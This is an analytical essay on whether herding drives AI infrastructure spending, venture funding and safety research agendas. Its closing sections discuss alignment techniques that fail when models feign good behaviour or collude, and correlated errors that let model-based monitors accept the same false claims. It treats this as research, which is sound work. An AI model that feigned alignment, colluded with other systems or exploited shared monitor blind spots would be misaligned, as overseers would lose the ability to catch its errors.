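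Here $z$ is the AI sector's productivity, $\alpha$ is the share of its output that pays for capital, $r$ is the return investors require and $\delta$ is the rate at which equipment loses value. The term $\Omega$ equals 1 if productivity will not jump again and is higher if it might. Because $K^*$ is proportional to $z$, companies whose productivity suddenly triples want three times as much capital, and they invest heavily until they have it.

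Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment they expect through 2027. They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, so the chances of zero, one and two further jumps are 25%, 50% and 25%. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030.

Their argument is somewhat persuasive because the companies' managers would not normally risk bankruptcy without strong evidence. Wachter and Wachter think these firms could go bankrupt if profits do not grow in line with the spending. The managers may also know things that outsiders don't, such as how much computing power customers have asked for.

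However, the method treats all the spending as evidence about the technology. If a contest makes companies hold 1.5 times as much capital as the technology justifies, a productivity jump of roughly 1.8-fold could explain the same investment. Wachter and Wachter note that even their lowest growth figure is about ten times what economists get by adding up AI's effects on individual tasks. Managers might know better than these economists, or they might be overspending because of competition. Spending data cannot be used to tell which is true, because both models can fit the same figures.

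### Optimism that leaves something behind

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes how investors could be too optimistic about AI without wasting all their money. Investors overestimate the return on AI capital, so share prices rise and companies build more. AI systems then do work that people used to do, which shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of what they earn. The extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, and lower rates make it worthwhile to maintain a much larger stock of AI capital than before.

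The economy in Caballero's model therefore has two stable states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. Investors with accurate beliefs would never move it from the first to the second, but overoptimistic investors can if they install enough capital before the evidence corrects them. Share prices fall when the correction comes, but companies keep replacing the data centres as they wear out. Workers then earn higher wages, although a smaller share of total income, while the investors who financed the boom bear the losses on their shares. If the correction comes too early, the economy slides back to the first state.

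Caballero assumes that all investors hold the same belief, so his model does not need herding either, though copying could explain how they came to share the same mistaken optimism. A cascade would also fit his account because modest bad news could end it, making an early correction more likely than if investors had each studied the evidence and become optimistic independently.

VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles in new technology can bring benefits when they are funded by shares, but are more worrying when they are funded by debt, especially bank loans. Companies have recently moved towards bonds and private credit to fund the AI boom, which weakens the case for being relaxed about a possible bubble.

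AI capital also wears out quickly. After the telecoms bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived assets cheaply. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that this will not happen with AI chips, because their useful lives are too short. Alphabet's accounts partly support this. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of the company's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years.

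This does not refute Caballero's argument, since companies in his model keep replacing what wears out, but it does give them less time. If investors lose confidence for six years, most of the servers will need replacing before it returns, and only the buildings and power connections will be left.

### If the returns disappoint

The three models give different accounts of what would follow a disappointment:

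| Model | Why companies spend so much | If returns disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Rungcharoenkitkul | They want to take business from rivals | A bust that is deeper after a larger boom, with forced sales of chips and failures that spread between companies |
| Wachter and Wachter | Productivity has jumped and may jump again | Companies have more capital than they want, so they cut investment, and some may go bankrupt |
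| Caballero | Investors overestimate the returns | Share prices fall, and the capital survives only if companies have already built enough of it |

A crash would therefore not show which model is right, because investment could fall in all three. Researchers would learn more if AI succeeded. If it raises productivity as much as managers hoped but hyperscalers still earn poor returns, competition probably led them to overspend. If they earn good returns, Wachter and Wachter's assumption will be more plausible. Caballero's model would gain support if share prices fell sharply but companies kept replacing their servers.

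BIS compares AI with canals in the 1830s, railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. All four were real breakthroughs that attracted too much capital, and each boom ended in recession. Because the list includes only booms that ended badly, we can't tell from it how often booms end that way. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found little evidence that such booms raise growth for long afterwards, which counts somewhat against Caballero's hopeful case.

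### How executives justify the spending

Executives mostly defend their plans by pointing to customers. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, according to Chittum. Such demand would justify building more even if Microsoft had no rivals. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because some of the customers are AI developers spending money their suppliers invested in them, and because demand may fall once a company charges enough to cover its costs.

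On Amazon's October call, which Fitzgerald quotes, management described AI as "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in". This fits a contest that favours whoever commits early. The view of Alphabet's chief executive that underinvesting is much riskier than overinvesting also fits, if underinvesting means losing the market to someone else.

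However, an executive who feared making a mistake alone could say the same things, since she too would find underinvesting riskier than overinvesting. The executives don't mention keeping up with other companies in these remarks, but an executive who was spending investors' money to avoid blame would be unlikely to tell them so.

Comparing companies whose leaders face different career risks is more useful. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its votes, so shareholders cannot dismiss him for a mistake that other companies avoided. If fear of dismissal were driving the boom, Meta should have been slower to join it. Its spending grew 2.6-fold between 2023 and 2025, about as fast as at companies with hired chief executives. This fits a contest between the companies better than it fits reputational herding, but the evidence is weak because there are only four companies, and a founder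 can also care about his reputation.

### Failing together on purpose

Companies might also make the same bet because they expect a rescue if they all fail. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed in 2007 how this could happen with banks. When one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it. When many fail at once, too few healthy banks are left to buy them, so the government has a strong reason to rescue them. Each bank then has an incentive to lend to the same industries as the others, so that if it fails, the others will fail too. Economists call this collective moral hazard.

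Suppose two banks each have a 20% chance of failing, and a failure costs a bank's owners 100 unless both fail, in which case the government covers the loss. If the banks make unrelated investments, each has a 16% chance of failing alone, so its owners expect to lose 16. If they make the same investments, either both fail or neither does, so the owners lose nothing. But the chance that the government has to rescue both rises from 4% to 20%.

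Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole showed in 2012 that the rescue need not target particular firms. If many borrowers are in trouble, a central bank may cut interest rates for everyone, so a cautious firm gives up profits in good times without being much safer in bad ones. Each firm's best choice depends on what the others do, as in a contest, but this differs from herding because nobody is learning from anyone else's decision or trying to look competent.

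There is little evidence that AI companies think this way. In November 2025 Friar suggested that a government guarantee could help to finance AI infrastructure, but then said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Even if a company did want a guarantee, that would not show that it had copied its rivals to make a rescue more likely. The Asset accepts that an AI bust could hurt credit markets, banks and perhaps the government, but sees no persuasive argument that technology companies are too big to fail.

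Lenders do not seem to be counting on a rescue either. BIS reports that some AI firms have begun to pay slightly more to borrow relative to safe borrowers. Lenders who expected the government to repay them would have no reason to charge more. A general cut in interest rates is more plausible, because American households own so many shares that a crash could reduce their spending and slow the economy. But high oil prices could raise inflation and stop central banks from cutting rates much, so companies can hardly rely on this kind of rescue.

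### How a boom or bust could affect safety

The best-documented link between this spending and safety is that several developers are getting more computing power at about the same time. Wachter and Wachter expect that in 2027 Amazon will begin supplying large amounts of its own AI chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet will deliver much of the hardware it has promised to customers. Developers that receive new chips together may train much more capable models together, which would leave them less time to learn from one another's failures. The delivery plans are public, but nobody can yet know whether the developers will release their models at the same time. The chips could also help safety researchers, who need computing power to test large models.

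Heavy fixed costs could also push companies to release models before they finish testing them. A three-month delay is expensive for a company with idle data centres and loan payments to make. The financial part of this argument is well documented. Alphabet must pay for its purchases whether or not its products sell, and Meta has told investors that Muse, its AI model, will become profitable only once it is cheaper to run and earns revenue on a large scale.

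The other half is speculative, since there is no well-documented case of a developer cutting its safety tests short to meet its debts. Large investments might even make a company more careful, because a serious accident could lead regulators to shut down the product that was supposed to pay for the investment. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon the company needs the money. A developer with ten years to repay its investors has time to protect its reputation, but one that has to raise money next month may not survive long enough to benefit from caution.

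A bust could lead developers to lay off safety staff, especially those whose work brings in no revenue. This is also speculative, because there has been no general AI bust since the spending began. A joint bust would do more damage than separate ones. If one developer runs out of money, its safety researchers can take their knowledge to a rival, but if all developers cut costs at once, many will have to leave the field. Failures could also spread through circular stakes and leave fewer developers, with less variety in their safety methods.

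On the other hand, a bust would probably slow the growth of AI capabilities, because developers could afford fewer chips and would run smaller experiments. That could give safety researchers and governments time to catch up. The time gained would depend on who ended up with the existing chips. In a forced sale, a less careful developer might buy computing power it could not have afforded during the boom. The short life of AI chips limits this danger, but a chip that will be obsolete in three years can still train dangerous models until then.

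## Venture capital and the funding of different technical approaches

Unlike a hyperscaler, a new AI laboratory has no profits to spend, so venture investors help to decide which technical approaches get tried. In 2025 AI companies received 61% of the world's venture capital ($258.7 billion of $427.1 billion), up from 30% in 2022, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. But AI companies had raised almost as much in 2021, when total venture investment exceeded $800 billion. Their share has risen since then because investors cut back on everything else.

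More recent figures come from Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding and counts it somewhat differently. AI companies received about 80% of venture funding in the first quarter of 2026 (Digital Applied, 2026) and 64% in the third, or $102 billion of $159 billion (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026).

Much of the venture capital invested in AI goes to a few companies. The median AI deal in 2025 was worth $5 million, but the five largest came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the total. In the first quarter of 2026, four companies took around 65% of all venture capital worldwide. Funding was less concentrated in the third quarter, when a record 27 companies each raised $1 billion or more and together took about a third of the money.

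This concentration does not show that investors are herding, or even that they all favour one design. Infrastructure and hosting companies received 42% of AI venture capital in 2025, and a data centre can run many kinds of model. Only nine of the 27 firms that led the most funding by value that year were venture capital firms, according to CryptoRank. *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that corporate investors took part in deals worth 87.9% of the money going to American AI start-ups. A chip maker, for example, may invest in a laboratory mainly to sell it chips, whatever other investors think of the laboratory's ideas.

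### Why venture investors may follow one another

Venture firms usually fund a start-up for one stage of work, after which it has to raise more. For example, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, raised over $3 billion in its third round of 2026, at three times its May valuation, according to *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Early investors therefore depend on later ones. Suppose an investor can pay $10 million for a stake that has a 50% chance of being worth $40 million, but only if others fund the next round. If she is sure that they will, she expects a profit of $10 million. If she thinks there is only a 40% chance that they will, she expects to lose $2 million and declines, though her opinion of the technology is the same. This differs from herding in the narrow sense because her payoff depends on what others do. The same is true in an investment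 contest, but here other investors' money makes her investment more worthwhile.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Financing Risk and Innovation* that investors choose less innovative companies because of "financing risk", the danger that later funding will not be available. An investor could protect a start-up from this risk by giving it more money at the beginning, but would then lose the chance to stop funding it if early results were bad.

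Suppose a novel project needs $20 million for an experiment that has a 30% chance of working. If it works, another $80 million will produce a company worth $250 million. An investor who pays in stages expects a profit of $31 million, but one who commits the whole $100 million at the start expects to lose $25 million. A safer project with the same costs, a 90% chance of success and a final value of $125 million would be profitable either way. If fear of a funding drought leads investors to commit all the money at the start, it therefore harms the novel project more.

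Investors may also learn from one another. One firm usually leads a funding round by studying the start-up and negotiating the price, and others then decide whether to join. If the lead firm is famous, its decision may start a cascade, in which others join because it did, and it may be the only investor that has seriously assessed the start-up.

In public markets, share prices rise as people buy, which protects against cascades. But investors who join the same venture round usually all pay the price the lead investor negotiated, so investing within a round is close to the original cascade model, in which the price is fixed. Doubters also cannot easily bet against a private company. The price can change in the next round, but by then investors may see the previous round as a reason to invest.

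Fund managers also have reason to follow one another to protect their reputations. They have to raise new funds from pension funds and university endowments, which compare them with other managers long before most of their investments have paid off. A manager with no stake in a company that every rival has invested in has to explain that choice to them.

Venture capitalists are punished less than most other investors for making a bad investment that their peers avoided. About half of the start-ups in one sample returned nothing to their investors, and in another study 10% of investments produced 85% of the returns. Another failure is therefore unremarkable, but a single unusual success can make an investor's career. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, when larger companies already dominated internet search, and sold its stake for $4 billion. A partner at Bessemer Ventures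 had declined to meet Google's founders. A fund manager who only copies her peers will do about as well as they do, so she will struggle to attract clients who want the best fund.

### What investors fund in hot markets

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tested whether investors who follow one another into a boom fund worse companies or riskier ones. Both kinds should fail more often, but riskier companies should achieve more when they succeed, and worse companies less.

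One study followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, tracking them until the end of 2010. It counted a quarter as active if investors funded more start-ups than in the median quarter of the same period.

| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
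| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at flotation | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in first three years* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Companies that went public only.

The companies funded in active quarters were riskier, but their expected value was higher. Multiplying the chance of going public by the average value gives about $38 million per start-up in active quarters and $26 million in others. Investors did not necessarily earn more, because they also put more money into each company and may have paid higher prices for their stakes.

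The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf adjusted for industry, location and other differences. It also held when they compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet times, so careless newcomers arriving in a boom do not fully explain it. Removing start-ups funded during the internet bubble of 1998–2000 cut the estimated link with failure by more than half but did not eliminate it.

New technology could explain these results if it attracted money and was also risky. To separate its effect from that of abundant money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predicted venture funding from the amount raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Pension funds often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds tend to as well, for reasons that have little to do with new inventions. The extra venture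 money was still associated with riskier and more innovative start-ups, and the effects were larger than in the simple comparison. This supports the idea that abundant money itself makes investors more willing to experiment, provided that buyout fundraising does not predict how risky new technologies will be two years later.

These results count against the view that a rush of investment always narrows the range of approaches, but they measure how novel each company was, not how much the companies differed from one another. A hundred start-ups could all be unlike anything from the previous decade and still be close copies of each other. Crowding could even raise citation counts, because companies working on the same problem have more reason to cite one another's patents.

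The bigger successes in active quarters came mainly from investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced investors had about as many failures, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf could not tell whether these investors' successes were any bigger than in quiet quarters. They may have followed better-informed investors into the wrong companies, or the best start-ups may have turned them down.

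Gompers, Kovner and colleagues found in *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* that, between 1975 and 1998, the firms with the most experience in an industry increased their investments the most when public market signals about it were favourable. This fits the view that firms were responding to the same information better than the view that booms consisted mostly of novices copying experts, since the novices should then have reacted at least as strongly. However, experienced firms may also have found it easier to raise money quickly.

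Innovative companies are the most likely to lose support when markets cool. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* examines four decades of American patents and finds that venture-backed innovation falls more in recessions than innovation in general. Investors apparently save money for companies they already own and direct new funding to less innovative companies that are closer to profit. Herding may therefore narrow the range of funded technologies more in a bust than in a boom.

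### New laboratories with different designs

Investors have recently put large sums into two laboratories that reject the standard way of building language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are a dead end. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), wants to build "world models", which would learn how physical situations develop. Such a model might predict what happens to a glass pushed off a table.

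David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on programs that taught themselves to play games. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building a "superlearner" that would learn entirely by trial and error, without first training on human writing. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin make the case for it on behalf of Sequoia, one of the lead investors. They point out that Silver's Go-playing program became much stronger when it stopped learning from human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is weak evidence that the method will work for science or everyday tasks.

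| | AMI | Ineffable Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| First funding round | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $1.1 billion, April 2026 |
| Value including the new money | About $4.5 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Technical aim | World models of physical environments | Learning from experience, without human data |
| Lead investors | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital, Bezos Expeditions and others | Sequoia, Lightspeed |
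| Other investors include | Nvidia, Samsung, Temasek | Nvidia, DST Global, Index, Google |

The details of AMI's round come from SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) and The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. The details of Ineffable's round come from Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, and Trend Hunter's *Superintelligence Startup Fundraises*.

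Nvidia is the only investor on both lists, though neither list is complete. Ineffable's backers overlap much more with those of ordinary language-model companies. Lightspeed also helped lead a $13 billion round for Anthropic in 2025, and Lightspeed, Nvidia, DST Global and Index all invested in the French developer Mistral that year, according to S&P Global (2025).

This overlap could be a sign of independence, because an investor who copied the crowd would have no reason to own part of Ineffable as well as part of Anthropic. A firm with stakes in both will profit if either approach succeeds, so it can support the unpopular one without believing that the popular one will fail.

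Nvidia's position is different because it sells chips to laboratories of every kind. It has also announced that it is working with Ineffable's engineers to design computing systems for reinforcement learning. This could spare Ineffable some of the disadvantages that unusual designs face on existing hardware, but it could also make one more approach dependent on the same supplier.

### Different ideas or the same kind of founder

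Smith (2025) reports that LeCun was discussing a valuation of about $3.5 billion for AMI before it had launched and less than a month after he announced his departure from Meta. Three months later, investors agreed to that valuation, not counting the new money they were putting in. AMI then had about a dozen employees, so the valuation came to roughly $300 million per employee, and investors could hardly have based it on a product.

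Huang and Lin's announcement also emphasizes Silver's record. They call the investment "genuinely contrarian" and write that Silver "has ignored more consensus, more correctly, than almost anyone in the field". A founder's record is evidence, especially when nobody can test the idea yet. But every investor has that evidence, so many could want to back Silver without copying each other.

Famous founders can also raise this much money for less unusual plans. Thinking Machines Lab, a language model company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first round in 2025. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* reports that Reflection AI raised the same amount later that year. Former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection to build coding agents, and it has since turned to language models with downloadable weights. Rejecting language models evidently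 did not stop LeCun and Silver from raising money, but their reputations probably mattered more than the specific alternatives they proposed.

Investors are backing different ideas, but mostly ones with a famous advocate. An equally good design from an unknown team has a harder time raising money, and this may be getting worse. PitchBook, which tracks top venture investors' early deals, describes a shift towards "fewer, higher-value bets over early-stage diversification". A better test of this disadvantage would compare unknown and famous teams proposing similar designs, but start-ups that fail to raise money seldom appear in funding databases.

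Funding for the alternatives also remains small. AMI and Ineffable together raised $2.13 billion, less than half of 1% of the roughly $488 billion that AI start-ups raised in the first three quarters of 2026, based on the quarterly totals in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. Much of that total pays for chips and for selling existing products, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending. A billion dollars is still enough for a serious trial, and because each company received its money at the start, neither founder has to persuade new investors after the first disappointing experiment.

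Abundant funding will not protect AI start-ups forever. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that start-ups that last raised money in the hot market of 2021 now sell at a 59.1% discount when investors trade existing shares. If AI funding dries up in the same way, Cognition will at least have customers and annualised revenue of over $1.4 billion, but a laboratory still doing basic research may have nothing to show investors except its original idea.

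### How much of the money is for safety

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much venture capital goes to technical approaches that founders chose for safety reasons. Funding databases group companies by industry, size and stage, not by why they chose a design. Most funding specifically for safety research comes from AI companies' own budgets and from philanthropic and government grants.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is the largest recent example of a new laboratory with safety in its name. It raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 1% of AI venture funding for the first three quarters. This figure does not measure safety spending, because the company also aims to build superintelligence and can use the same computing power to make its models more capable.

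Including Anthropic would change the answer completely, because it presents safety as central to its purpose and its $65 billion round in May was worth another 13% of the total. But Anthropic builds large language models, so funding it adds little technical variety, even if the company uses them more carefully than its rivals do.

The investors Huang and Lin support Ineffable for its potential capability. They hope its system will discover new science and mathematics, and do not argue that its design would be easier to control. They expect the system to develop "non-human strategies for reasoning", which might be harder for people to check than a language model's written reasoning. But its developers would choose everything it learned from, which could make it easier to keep out some dangerous knowledge. An alternative design helps safety if it avoids a serious weakness of language models,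 but it can also introduce weaknesses that researchers have studied less.

### What would show that investors are herding

The most direct evidence of herding would be investors changing their minds because of another investor's decision. For example, a venture firm's partners might study a laboratory and rate it poorly, then invest after learning only that Sequoia will lead the round. The same investment would not be herding if they had rated the laboratory highly from the start.

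Even if investors change their minds about a start-up after Sequoia funds it, the reason could be that Sequoia's money makes the start-up more likely to survive until the next round. Researchers could control for this by studying companies that already had enough cash to become profitable. These companies would depend much less on later investors to survive. If investors follow famous firms because start-ups need further rounds of funding, a famous backer should matter less for these companies. If it mattered just as much, investors would more likely be treating the backer's name as evidence of the company's quality, or as protection for their own reputations.

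Career incentives can help show whether fund managers follow famous investors to protect their own reputations or because they think those investors are right. A manager who is about to ask clients to invest in a new fund has more to lose from looking foolish than one who has just raised a fund that will last for years. If the first manager follows famous investors more often, though both have similar experience and see similar companies, reputation is probably part of the reason. If both follow equally often, they may simply think the famous investors are right.

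Records from before each deal would be more useful than later returns for judging whether investors were right to follow others. Venture firms often write memos setting out the case for and against an investment, so researchers could start with old memos and compare what partners thought before and after they knew who else was investing. Later returns would also help, but so few investments produce most of the profits that researchers would need many deals and perhaps a decade of results.

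## Safety research agendas and methods that may fail together

AI safety research is a small field with few funders, so it can have its own fashions. It need not follow those of venture investors, who pay for little of it. A dataset compiled in 2026 shows how the field's priorities have changed. It covers 323 events in AI safety since 2005, along with grants and yearly counts of papers.

For years the field depended largely on one funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. Governments became large funders around 2023. They account for roughly $339 million of the $764 million in individual grants listed in the dataset, though some of the government money is announced budgets that agencies may not have spent yet.

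Two thirds of the nine events before 2014 were on foundations and strategy, such as the mathematics of idealised agents. That share fell to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share on technical work with real models rose to about 60%. Papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Twenty-four safety organisations started in 2024, many of them specialist groups of one to five people.

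The compiler of the event counts recorded recent years in far more detail than early ones, so better records may explain part of the apparent boom in new organisations. The paper counts come from keyword searches and are better for comparing trends than for measuring the size of a topic.

Judging by paper counts, interpretability did not crowd out other safety research between 2021 and 2025. The number of interpretability papers grew 9.5-fold, while the total number of safety papers grew nearly 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813.

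### Whether the field is too insular

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers are at risk of groupthink. Many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and share funders, offices and friends. They often publish on their own forums instead of at academic conferences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge in interpretability research "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had little to gain from this criticism.

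The article also describes criticism of research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The critics compare this work to ape language studies from about 50 years ago, whose researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. They take the risk of scheming seriously, but worry that most of the papers come from a few overlapping groups of authors who already expect dangerous AI.

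Safety researchers save time by skipping peer review and by working with people they already know and trust. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Skipping peer review may also sacrifice less scrutiny than it seems to, since some overworked reviewers in computer science now hand papers to ChatGPT.

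Researchers in a close community may still disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, describes more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer expected. However, many of the 17 held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Experts can also disagree about the future while relying on the same methods.

The grant figures give only weak support to Hendrycks's explanation. The dataset lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, far less than its share of papers would predict, so grantmakers can hardly have paid for the surge directly. They could have encouraged it through general grants and training programmes, and the figures leave out what Anthropic and other companies spend on their own research. A funding explanation fits safety evaluations better, since they had no dedicated grants in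 the dataset before 2024 and then received about $97 million, mostly from governments.

A researcher who chooses a topic because it has funding is responding to an incentive, not herding in the narrow sense. But if a hundred projects exist because one funder liked an idea, their number is weak evidence that the idea is good. Researchers would be herding if they doubted interpretability but worked on it anyway because respected colleagues do. Google DeepMind has announced that it is pulling back from some of its interpretability work, which provides a possible test. If the surge in interpretability work were a fragile cascade, news like this should lead other researchers to leave, even without new evidence about the methods.

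### Seven techniques and what could defeat them

Variety in research topics makes AI safer only if the resulting methods fail under different conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compare the failure conditions of seven techniques that aim to make AI systems safe through training or design.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers by following written rules. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

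In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.

The remaining two would need a different kind of training. Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, uses the combined result to train a stronger one, and repeats the process.

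| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
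| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

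Five of the seven conditions could each defeat human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training at the same time, so a developer that used all three would have less protection than it might seem. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition threatens both. Nobody knows yet whether debate works well enough in practice to make this combination useful.

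Developers could have ended up with similar methods without copying one another. The three techniques are cheap and suit the same training process, and RLHF also makes a product more useful to customers.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose a developer's main method fails 10% of the time. Adding a second method that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% chance.

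The analysis has serious limits. Dung and Mai reasoned about the techniques without testing them, and they call their work exploratory. Their table is inconsistent with their text on whether deception and collusion threaten iterated amplification. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and regulation, which may have different weaknesses. Techniques that share a weakness won't always fail together, because each condition creates only some chance of failure. Scientist AI and iterated amplification may look sturdier than they are, since nobody has built a leading system with either and seen what goes wrong.

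### Shared mistakes without copying

Software experiments provide firmer evidence about whether separate efforts fail independently. Engineers sometimes ask several teams to write the same program and let the versions vote on each output. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and were told not to discuss the task with one another.

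The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable, and six of them never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. They also mention an aircraft crash in which a single vibration affected all three parts of a system, two of which were spares.

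*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI systems wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in the million tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the improvement they would have seen if the programs had failed independently.

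Safety teams at different companies could overlook the same danger without copying one another, because they face the same hard problem, often with the same training and tools. Stopping them from herding would remove only one source of shared mistakes.

### When one model checks another

Language models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more possible answers to each question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

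Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Good models may also agree on a correct answer that the answer key mistakenly marks wrong. Both effects could exaggerate how much the models' weaknesses overlap, but they would not explain why two particular models agree almost every time.

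Shared errors matter for safety because developers use language models to check other models, both to grade answers during training and to monitor systems in use. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept the same false claim:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that the two checkers accept, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both will accept about 4.2%.

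Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between the errors of models from the same family, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered it to 0.26. For two checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time, that would reduce shared errors only from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each checker's error rate instead would reduce them to 2.0%. In the actual tests, mixed pairs both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

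Using the models' internal readings instead of their written answers reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Shared errors fell because the internal readings were more accurate, but the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before. Interpretability may therefore make each checker more accurate without making two checkers more independent.

Researchers can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers by checking for contradictions. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, both have made a mistake. But if both accept that it is larger and reject that it is smaller, this check can't distinguish them from two models that agree on the truth.

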